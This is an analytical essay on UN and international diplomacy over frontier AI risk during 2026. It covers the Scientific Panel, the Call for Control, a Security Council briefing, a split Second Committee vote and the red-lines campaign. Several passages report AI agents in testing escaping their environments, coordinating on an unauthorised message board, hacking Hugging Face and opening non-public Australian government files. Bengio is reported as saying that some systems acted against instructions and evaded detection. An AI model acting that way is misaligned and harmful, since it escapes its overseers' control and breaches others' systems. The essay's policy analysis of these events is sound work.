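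Neither the UN nor the Panel appears to have answered McNeil publicly. The Panel's report partly answers him, because its members had warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services could lose practical control over standards and safeguards, and had written only that the fund "may help". Their mandate also did not let them recommend the redistribution of control he wanted. That is a weak defence of the wider UN, which has no such restriction.

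The members' other partial answer was open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. A government that uses one can keep sensitive data within its borders and depends less on the model's developer, but it depends just as much on chipmakers. These models also carry the misuse risk that participants had debated at Bletchley. The Panel judged that developers of closed models have the most ability to limit misuse, though not enough, and that those who release open models have "almost none".

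Risk advocates therefore have good reason to fear the option that gives developing countries the most independence. The members suggested closing the safety gap between open and closed models, and noted that researchers want developers to test open models before publishing them. They did not say what should happen if a model fails such a test but a poorer country still wants it.

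## August to December 2026: Attention after AI incidents, and a split vote

Days after delegates left Geneva, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this only on 23 September, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

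By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had also said that development needed to slow, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them, and Donald Trump called the threat of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". In 2023 a suspicious diplomat could have treated American companies and the American government as one camp, but they now disagreed in public about whether the danger was real.

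### Warnings from UN officials

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote to states and frontier AI companies on 14 September, asking them to act urgently against "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). In 2024 he had argued mainly for putting human rights at the core of generative AI. The letter suggests that he had moved closer to the risk advocates.

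Guterres moved further. When he briefed the Security Council in September 2025, none of his four priorities was about frontier AI escaping control. The Center on International Cooperation noted that a year later he listed runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". Inequality is not an extinction risk, so he was using "existential" more loosely than the scientists who signed the extinction statement.

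On 16 September he asked the countries with the most advanced AI to contact one another, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. When reporters asked why he did not turn the following week's gathering of leaders into an AI summit, he said there was no time to prepare one properly, though he thought a serious summit made sense "at the right moment", Business Standard reported. On 22 September he proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He did not give member states a deadline for it until November.

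### What the 128 speeches were about

Speakers who dismissed the danger could still count among the 128 who mentioned AI. Trump was presumably one of them, since he told the Assembly that he "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The comparison with five delegations four years earlier also cannot show how much attention the incidents of 2026 added. Those five spoke in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the increase covers the whole period in which AI became a mass-market product.

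Climate change still came up in more speeches than AI. A spokesperson for the Assembly's president said that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised it, compared with just over 60% for AI on a preliminary count, according to Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026). But Reuters journalists judged in Geo News' *Six big takeaways from a turbulent week of UN diplomacy* (2026) that the debate over AI had largely pushed climate aside that week. Both can be right, since leaders may mention climate briefly and discuss AI at length.

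*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes speeches by eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Most of the quoted passages are about who gets the technology and who writes the rules, and none describes loss of control or a catastrophe. The selection is small, and a speaker may have raised catastrophic risk elsewhere in the same speech, but the passages fit the priorities governments had stated before Geneva.

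### Safety, fairness and a say in the rules

Several leaders from the Global South accepted that AI was dangerous and treated exclusion as part of the danger. According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026), John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned that poorly governed AI could expose critical systems, displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed ...".

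Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said it would be unforgivable not to regulate them, Xinhua reported. A risk advocate could agree with all of this, but Lula was objecting to the companies' power, which a slowdown they arranged among themselves would not have addressed.

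The Democratic Republic of the Congo made the argument twice. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the Assembly that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide", and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also tied Africa's minerals to the continent's claim to help write the rules. This argument was stronger than an appeal to fairness because the countries that build AI need those minerals.

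Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted rules that every state had had a chance to shape, and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Both positions were compatible with what the risk advocates wanted. Other governments were warier. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

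Nigeria was the most dismissive of the African governments quoted. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, reading the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which includes a sentence on catastrophic harm, less than three years earlier, but signing evidently had not committed it to putting that risk first.

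Such governments were thinking of AI's large potential gains. The World Bank had suggested in August that AI could let developing countries fit a century of development into ten years, provided they quickly dealt with shortages of power, connections and skills. The International Monetary Fund was much more cautious, estimating in July that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade. Even with a gain of that size, a finance minister would have reason to ask what a slowdown would cost.

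Pakistan's position is the most useful for judging the distrust explanation. Dar feared that a few countries and companies would use a slowdown to keep control of the technology, though he didn't deny the danger or dismiss the scientists. China had made a similar complaint to the Council in 2023. Three more years of evidence about AI's behaviour could not settle this worry, because it was about what governments and companies would do.

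### The Call for Control

The risk advocates' largest gain that week was a text that leaders signed in New York but did not put to the UN. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* with 22 signatories. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates among them. By the end of the week 30 had signed, according to *World leaders vow to tackle AI threat* (Daily Maverick, 2026), an article by two staff members of the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN.

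They wanted companies to test frontier models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems crossed defined levels of capability. Most of these requests make sense only if frontier AI could do very large-scale harm.

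The signatories did not define the levels of capability, create a body, bind anyone or ask for a slowdown. They described the risks as serious, according to *AI*, a Greek report on the launch by enikos.gr, whereas the governments at Bletchley had accepted the word "catastrophic".

The group was about as large as the one at Bletchley and asked for much more, but at its launch it no longer included the governments that mattered most: the United States, China, the United Kingdom and France. France's absence is odd, since its foreign minister was about to chair a Council meeting on the same subject. Macron had told the Assembly that a race to build frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part, which may partly explain its absence.

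Stubb said he would prefer an agency within the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he wanted to leave the UN connection open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of it, enikos.gr reported. Støre hoped the G7 and the United Kingdom, which was about to chair the G20, would take up the work. He and Stubb were considering a smaller forum, as the British had in 2023, this time partly because of Washington. Most UN members would again be outside it.

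### The Security Council on 23 September

France had to show that frontier AI fell within the Security Council's remit, which is threats to international peace and security. French diplomats argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. A European diplomat told Reuters beforehand that the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*.

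The argument about expertise is better. The Council had already required states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and AI that helps people make such weapons would raise the same problem. A war started by algorithms was hypothetical, but by then AI agents had entered one government's systems without anyone's permission. This made it harder to repeat Russia's 2023 complaint that the British offered no concrete link between AI and international security. France's case did not address the objection from Brazil and Ghana, which had wanted the discussion held where every country had a vote.

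Bengio told the Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Without a common definition, a company can call a break-in a failed test and report nothing.

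Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. If governments took his first statement literally, someone would need the power to judge the evidence and stop a company from building the system. Xinhua mentions no request from him for a body with that power.

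Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most governments would have given up little by agreeing, because the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited such weapons since 1975. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems so that states could assess frontier models themselves, which was a more demanding request. The convention has no inspectors, largely because governments never agreed on how to verify compliance.

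Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, complicated the case for restrictions. The Indian Express reported that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. Since safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers, a developing country with a small security staff might conclude that it needed open and less restricted models, the kind that worry many risk advocates.

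The two leading AI powers replied very differently. Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices and build national capacity instead of creating a regulatory scheme. His premise is also a good argument for a shared scientific assessment, but seven months earlier the United States had voted against the membership of the UN panel that produces one.

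Fu Cong of China called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight given to development and security. He also accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology news site CNews. In the available accounts, he did not offer to limit what Chinese companies could build.

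Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or accept standards they had not adequately helped to write. Dar gave his warning about gatekeeping at the same meeting, so even in a session on frontier AI risk, two developing countries raised the question of who would decide as well as what to do.

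Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The meeting was a briefing, and no Council resolution or agreed statement is on record as having followed.

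### The Panel's brief on AI agents

As the Assembly opened, members of the Scientific Panel published a thematic brief on AI agents and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they described how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

The brief mattered because it gave diplomats an account of the attack from experts whom the Assembly had appointed. Until then, they had to cite companies, private researchers or the press. The brief also addressed part of an earlier criticism, that the Panel's evidence on deception came mostly from laboratories and older research. But one attack during a test cannot show how often agents escape control or how likely a catastrophe is.

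### The American and Chinese incident channel

Guterres had asked the leading AI powers to contact each other, and they did so outside the UN. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, The Straits Times reported. The United States announced an incident channel the day after the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation called it a "narrow US–China deal".

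Such a channel could help in an emergency. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was under attack. The arrangement also shows that the Trump administration would cooperate on at least some AI dangers when it could work with one rival and without a global regulator.

The channel was a mixed result for the risk advocates at the UN. It brought in the two governments that had stayed away from the Call for Control, but it did not require anyone to test a model or delay its release. It also excluded the other 191 UN members, even though Australia had just learned that an incident at an American company had reached Australian files.

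### The vote of 24 November

Two months later, the UN's Second Committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a 13-paragraph resolution, drafted by Russia, on supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The incidents seem to have had no influence on the text.

Reports give two dates for the vote and two counts of abstentions. EconoTimes, relying on a UN press release dated 25 November, put the vote on that day, while the Russian mission put it on 24 November. The committee must have voted on the 24th, because Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the result at 04:49 UTC on the 25th, shortly before midnight on the 24th in New York.

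Russian diplomats counted 42 abstentions, while the UN release, as EconoTimes reported it, gave 47. The UN's figure is probably correct, because it would mean that 183 states took part, in line with the 184 and 183 that took part in votes on two other drafts in the same batch. With 42 abstentions, the total would be 178. The difference does not change the result.

Supporters of the draft affirmed a central role for the UN in discussing non-military AI and called for wider access to the technology in developing countries. They opposed a few states and companies monopolising it, and wanted human rights respected throughout an AI system's life. None of the published accounts mentions catastrophic risk, loss of control or the break-ins of that summer. Russia could have included these topics under the draft's subject, since the Panel had just published its brief on agents.

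Western governments gave mostly procedural reasons for voting against the draft. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and would influence a separate UN process on digital policy (probably the coming review of the Compact) before substantive discussions had begun. The United Kingdom complained that the text lacked consensus, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected to the substance, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

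Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, called the Western arguments pretexts and said the real dispute was over sharing technology and development aid, Sputnik reported. His claim is hard to accept in full, because the same Western governments had sponsored or accepted texts with similar language on access in 2024 and 2025, although this text's explicit attack on monopolies went further. The sponsor may also have mattered. Russia was at war in Ukraine, and Belarus and North Korea were among the co-sponsors, so European governments had a political reason to vote no that they did not need to state.

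Brazil, India, China, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. Mexico also voted in favour, but its delegate asked members to respect the mandates they had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia, whose ambassador had helped run the Compact negotiations, abstained because poorer countries had no secured funds for the travel and staff they needed to take part properly in the second Dialogue, planned for New York in May 2027.

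Developing countries split on the vote, so it was not simply a contest between the West and the Global South. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so at least 50 of them did not vote for the Russian draft, a text about access and monopoly. China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building had attracted more than 140 sponsors. Developing countries wanted much of what was in the Russian draft, but many were unwilling to back a Russian proposal or did not want its contents enough to take sides.

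The vote is a limited test of the drafting explanation. Russia got an AI text through the committee over the objections of the United States, the European Union and Japan, so a sponsor could succeed there without consensus. Yet the text seems to have contained no more on catastrophic risk than the earlier consensus texts. Another sponsor would have made the test stronger, since Russia had doubted the risk in 2023 and opposed any supranational oversight. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, and no plenary vote is on record from the first days of that month.

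### Why attention rose

The Panel's July report cannot have caused most of the change by itself. A Reuters article by Le Poidevin carried its warning around the world, but the Geneva meeting took place only days later and the co-chairs' summary had no clear place for catastrophic risk. By September, however, AI systems had broken into real organisations and the people who built them were asking to slow down.

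The signatories' stated reasons for backing the Call for Control are the most direct evidence of what moved governments. They pointed to AI systems that had got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and to the attack on Hugging Face. They also mentioned warnings from scientists and technology executives, Hindustan Times reported. This suggests that the incidents persuaded them most and the warnings added support.

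The companies' statements explain the timing of the UN warnings better than the attack does. The attack took place in July, but the strongest public warnings from Türk and Guterres came in mid-September, within days of the calls from Amodei and other company heads. According to Business Standard, Guterres was responding to Amodei's proposal when he spoke on 16 September. The timing could be a coincidence, because UN officials always make their main appeals just before leaders arrive in late September.

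The three causes are also hard to separate. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, OpenAI's head then told the Council about the risks, and the Panel's members wrote about the same attack. A reasonable reading is that the incidents made the old warning credible, the companies publicized it at the right moment, and the Panel supplied an official account. All of this concerns attention to safety, whereas much of the wider interest in AI, including many of those 128 speeches, would probably have existed without any incident, because governments also cared about jobs, growth and access.

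### Why no obligation followed

No government is on record as having submitted a UN resolution requiring anyone to test, license or limit frontier AI. Leaders gave speeches in September, and the signatories of the Call for Control asked UN members only to "explore" an institution. By November, Russia's was the only new AI text before the Second Committee.

US opposition explains why the Security Council took no binding action. Trump had rejected any global scheme, Kratsios repeated the point in the Council, and the United States could veto a decision. But US opposition does not explain why nobody tried the General Assembly, where the Russian draft passed even though the United States voted against it. An Assembly resolution could not have bound OpenAI, but it could have recognised the risk or ordered negotiations on an institution with inspectors.

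The supporters of the Call for Control may have held back because they still hoped to win over the United States and China, and a recorded vote against Washington would have made that harder. Stubb told Politico that guardrails would be in both countries' interest, enikos.gr reported. The supporters may also have doubted that they had the votes. On 24 November Norway, Canada and Australia, all supporters of the Call, voted against a text that Brazil, India and Mexico supported. Any majority for frontier AI rules would need countries from both sides of that vote.

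Developing countries could agree to support testing and verification if richer ones paid for computing power, training and a place in the negotiations. The September signatories took a step towards such a deal by asking for all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, but reports of the Call mention no money for this. Guterres will also leave office before the one-year deadline he set in November.

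## What the advocates concluded

Very few risk advocates have publicly explained why they won so little at the UN. No retrospective by Bengio has come to light, nor has any reaction to the adopted Compact from the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society or the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva non-profit that follows UN negotiations on AI. Most of the lessons on record come from campaign statements, replies on internet forums and one funding application. The advocates who wrote them wanted to keep campaigning and needed donors and allies, so they had little reason to dwell on failure.

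### After the Compact

Two of these groups had tried to get frontier AI into the Compact. The Simon Institute's *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* recommended focusing on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, because nobody could yet reliably align them with human values. The Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN* reports that the institute collected the views of 25 organisations and sent the UN Secretariat its own feedback. The feedback covered four issues, including identifying and reducing risks, technological partnership and shared prosperity.

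The institute had worked on development at the UN before. For the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, an earlier UN initiative, it joined Finland, France and several UN bodies in recommending an advisory group on AI. That group would have built capacity, given more countries a say and used AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. So at least one leading risk group already knew before the defeat of 2024 that developing countries cared about these things, but its approach still did not get a sentence on catastrophic risk into the Compact.

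Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, gave the most confident verdict on the Compact. They had helped prepare for it as rapporteurs of the Advisory Body, so they were partly assessing their own work. Bremmer and Schaake (2024) wrote in October that global cooperation remained possible, and in a reprint in Philstar (2024) they judged that the UN had "passed the test" on AI. They were also judging whether governments could agree on anything at all and whether the Global South had a part in it, and the Compact did well by that measure.

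### What the red lines organisers learned

The organisers of the 2025 red lines call were more candid, mainly because readers questioned them. When they posted the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI risk, one reader was disappointed that it didn't mention extinction. The organisers replied that they had hesitated a lot over the word, but left it out because it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing". They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which early signatories had told them was more concrete for policymakers.

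Another commenter supported them, writing from experience that most people in regulation either knew too little about existential risk to engage with it or became more sceptical as they learned how much experts disagreed about probabilities and timelines. This is one anonymous account, but it is among the few direct reports that expert disagreement made officials more sceptical.

The milder wording achieved its immediate purpose, since more than 200 prominent people signed the red lines call, but no government mentioned the call in the Security Council in 2025. Mild wording may also have helped in 2026, when the Call for Control described the risks as serious and 30 leaders signed it, though the attack on Hugging Face, which happened between the two calls, may have influenced them too.

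The organisers also chose not to name any specific prohibition. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who started the project and directs CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, wrote in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". He added that even the core team could not agree on the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good.

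The LessWrong user habryka replied that it was confusing for a call for red lines not to contain any. He had kept reading, expecting to find one, and the examples in the FAQ looked to him like ordinary targets for AI regulation. He also criticized a line that Guterres had proposed to the Council, that AI must never lower the barriers to prohibited weapons. He argued that existing systems already gave some help with biological weapons, so the line, taken literally, would require an immediate ban on all AI development.

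Habryka's criticism is strong because a diplomat can't draft a resolution from a request for unspecified limits. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda that followed the call, still listed identifying good red lines and designing the international agreement as work to be done. Segerie's defence is that the wording had to come out of a negotiation. Treaties are usually worded that way, but somebody has to put forward a first draft, and no government put one forward.

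The organisers admitted to one clear mistake, underestimating how long the project would take. Some of the team had expected to finish within ten days of the Paris summit in February 2025, but it took until September. Segerie had expected it to take longer than they did, but he wrote that even he was "off by an order of magnitude".

### The plan for 2026 and what came of it

In late December 2025, CeSIA sought at least $150,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund to turn the signatures into an agreement. Its application, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, proposed six months of diplomacy and technical work. With nine days left, it had raised nothing. Longview Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, but no money had arrived.

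CeSIA had reason to present its plan favourably in the application. The application quotes an expert in UN diplomacy who gave the plan a "significant chance of success" with enough resources, and it lists the same man among the project's advisers. It also reports that other organisations with similar aims that were active at the UN had told CeSIA they would not work on red lines. CeSIA had no obvious reason to invent this, and it means the coalition was small even among the non-profits.

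CeSIA wanted a "champion state" to sponsor a General Assembly resolution, as Austria had done on autonomous weapons, and hoped it would be France. Most of the plan's stages also appear in the original call and in an interview in CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*.

| Hoped-for step in 2026 | What happened by early December |
|---|---|
| States endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February | The final declaration had seven "chakras", or pillars, and CeSIA judged that it contained no constraints |
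| G7 leaders commit in June to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in an emergency | Leaders met the heads of AI companies, but no such commitment has come to light |
| The Geneva Dialogue consults on red lines and lists them in its outcome | The co-chairs listed none among the areas of convergence |
| The Scientific Panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The Panel's members published a brief on AI agents and misalignment |
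| The General Assembly passes a resolution, or willing states launch treaty talks | Neither happened |

CeSIA had also set out seven levels of success, from documenting its own work to a UN resolution that starts negotiations. It could claim the second level, greater awareness among senior policymakers, though OpenAI's agents had done a lot to raise it. It could perhaps claim part of the third, a norm that countries should coordinate on risk thresholds, because the Call for Control asked governments to meet when AI systems crossed defined levels of capability. It could not reach the sixth and seventh levels, which required an agreed text from the G7 or the UN.

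France acted without sponsoring a resolution. After the Security Council met in September 2026, Segerie wrote that France had got the Council to treat loss of control of AI as a matter of international peace and security for the first time. When a reader congratulated him, he replied that CeSIA was only one of the groups pushing for AI safety in France. No public evidence shows how much any of them influenced the French government, which had its own reasons for wanting a prominent role.

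His reports from the Council also tend to be optimistic. After the 2025 debate he wrote that almost all members favoured regulation or red lines. But the Chinese and French statements he quoted were about autonomous weapons or human control in general, and both governments could have made them without knowing of his campaign.

### Evidence first, and capacity-building alongside

The red lines organisers had wanted the Scientific Panel to describe verifiable limits before governments negotiated them. Many diplomats also wanted to start from shared evidence. On 5 February 2026 the United Nations Foundation, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted a meeting of ambassadors, UN officials, companies and civil society in New York. According to the Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), participants thought the Panel should clarify risks and trade-offs without prescribing policy.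 They advised it to state disagreements openly and explain the assumptions behind them.

This was sound advice, but in July the Panel's members did not follow it on loss of control. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that speakers in Geneva, like the Panel, acknowledged a widening gap between what AI can do and the methods for managing its risks. The Panel's agreed assessment therefore helped to get the subject discussed, but two months later the co-chairs did not include that subject in their list of common ground.

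By July 2026 Segerie had come to argue that the bottleneck was political will, not research. He later cited a poster by Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper, who had traced 1,002 published findings from tests of AI systems. Of the 185 findings about a named company, one had led to binding policy action. Other forum members objected that tests have uses besides persuading politicians to act. They said a company needs tests to decide whether to release a model, and a government that requires companies to keep their models' reasoning readable needs tests to measure how readable it is.

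The objection is right about the purpose of tests, but Segerie's figures still weaken the case that evidence will produce rules without further effort. CeSIA's own data also weaken it. CeSIA classified statements by politicians in nearly 200,000 documents from 19 countries and international organisations. Loss of control was the fourth most discussed AI risk, but politicians had mostly not acted on it.

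Participants at the February meeting also concluded that AI governance "must be pursued alongside AI capacity-building, not in isolation". Governments had told the organisers of the Geneva Dialogue that they did not want to choose between innovation and safety, or between development and human rights. Most participants were not risk advocates, but the Future of Life Institute had taken a similar position on the Compact, and in September 2026 its president still said capacity-building was welcome.

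The Geneva meeting tested the joint agenda on safety and AI divides, because its programme gave each a theme. The risks discussed in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) were those "emerging from the widening technological gap" between countries, and the word "risk" came to mean being left behind. The joint agenda gained goodwill and a well-attended meeting, but no wording on catastrophic risk.

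Nobody has offered to fund capacity-building in return for support on testing. Advocates can praise capacity-building without spending anything, and a finance ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka would notice that.

No advocate has publicly concluded that people from the Global South should deliver the message. The red lines organisers had Maria Ressa announce their call at the UN, which suggests that some of them thought a speaker from the Global South would help, but they published no reasoning about it.

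### Specific limits and national laws after September 2026

Nine days after Segerie wrote about political will, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which he called the cleanest test he could have asked for. He thought a "warning shot", an alarming event short of catastrophe, changes policy only if someone turns it into a demand, and that the field was doing this much too slowly. He advised AI governance organisations to set aside all other work for at least a day and use the event. He also wrote that it was time to state the red lines more clearly, along with the conditions under which a company could end a pause, although a year earlier he had thought that naming a line would end the project.

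On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, a group that holds events on AI safety for diplomats, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). They had moved from an open list of limits to a single one, though they did not say that the vaguer call had failed.

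The Future of Life Institute asked for the same thing that day as part of a longer list. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wrote that pacing, coordination and capacity-building were welcome but that the situation required "practical solutions". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, is the institute's president. He wanted every country to:

- license AI companies, which would have to guarantee that a system was controllable and safe before building it and again before releasing it
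- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm was significant
- halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement
- shut companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements

Four days later the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, answered the Call for Control by asking for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

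Aguirre's demands are far more specific than those in the red lines call, but they probably don't reflect lessons the institute learned at the UN. It had already asked for regulators, liability and action by national governments in its 2023 pause letter. Market exclusion is new, and the threat of it would give countries without frontier companies some power over those that have them. India or Brazil could use this threat effectively, but a small country that carried it out would mostly lose access to the technology, which many governments at the UN feared more than anything else.

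A limit on recursive self-improvement also raises the drafting problem that Segerie had worried about. A reader of the 2025 post had asked him where to draw the line, since companies already used AI to write code and evaluate models. If the rule required a human in the loop, a company could have someone approve whatever the AI proposed. The question became harder over the next year. By September 2026, Segerie noted, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development, up from almost nothing in January. CeSIA had also found that OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds, one at a fivefold acceleration of AI research and the other at a twofold one, so governments would have to choose a number on which even the leading companies disagreed.

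Advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons had a specific demand and a large majority in the General Assembly, but these were not enough to secure the treaty. In the same week, the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and others. Ministers and UN officials there called for treaty negotiations to start at a conference in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). But by late 2026, Goldberg was asking Renata Dwan of the United Nations Foundation about a "recent setback" to the treaty in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, which is consistent with the Russian report of a delay until 2028.

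### Whether to work through the UN

Some critics thought the advocates should work outside the UN. One commenter on the red lines post called the UN "basically a mafia organization" that did a lot of signalling and did not represent humanity. The commenter thought change would come only if ordinary people stopped using AI. The organisers doubted that many people would stop.

Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece from April, made a more moderate criticism. It accepted the General Assembly as a legitimate place to discuss artificial general intelligence but called the Scientific Panel the wrong instrument, because its mandate was too broad and it lacked urgency. It called instead for an emergency session and a dedicated agency, as the former Assembly presidents' experts had proposed. Its prediction that the Panel would miss the subject was too pessimistic, since the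 Panel's members wrote about catastrophic outcomes and loss of control three months later. The other concern that the article raised, that people would cite the Panel widely but do little in response, has held up better.

CeSIA never gave up on the UN, but it planned to turn to the G7 and other willing democracies if agreement in the General Assembly proved impossible, and it thought that even bilateral agreements would help. The record of smaller groups is mixed. The Call for Control went further than any UN text, and Washington and Beijing set up their incident channel without the UN. But the AI summits, also held outside the UN, moved in the same direction as UN resolutions. Bletchley brought together 28 governments, and its declaration included a sentence about catastrophe. New Delhi had official delegations from more than 80 countries, and one of its pillars was about democratising AI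 resources, as CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* described. The larger number of countries is not the only possible cause of this shift, because the hosts chose the themes. Still, it is hard to blame UN procedure alone when a summit without it produced much the same kind of text.

Smaller groups also invite the complaint China has made since 2023. Fu Cong warned the Security Council in September 2026 against "a petty us-vs-them clique in the tech sector", according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). Guterres, who had asked the leading AI countries to agree on guardrails among themselves, also said it was "absolutely essential to have everybody on board" at any summit, Business Standard reported. Britain's plan to seek a single set of global standards through the G20 in 2027 would involve more countries than a small group but not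 all of them. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, but it works by consensus, so Washington could block a text there too.

Those who defended the UN mostly cited fairness. The Future of Life Institute had described it as the one organisation where all countries can join the conversation. In July 2026, Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* made the same case from the perspective of Asia and the Pacific, where AI systems were arriving faster than anyone could evaluate them. The article explains that policymakers there were so busy keeping up with foreign technology that "we've barely moved the needle" on catastrophic and existential risk.

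Both sides can use that admission. Advocates who want quick results could take it as a reason to approach the governments that already understand the danger. But officials from Fiji or Laos are unlikely to hear the argument at a G7 summit, and each of those countries has one vote in the General Assembly, just as France does.
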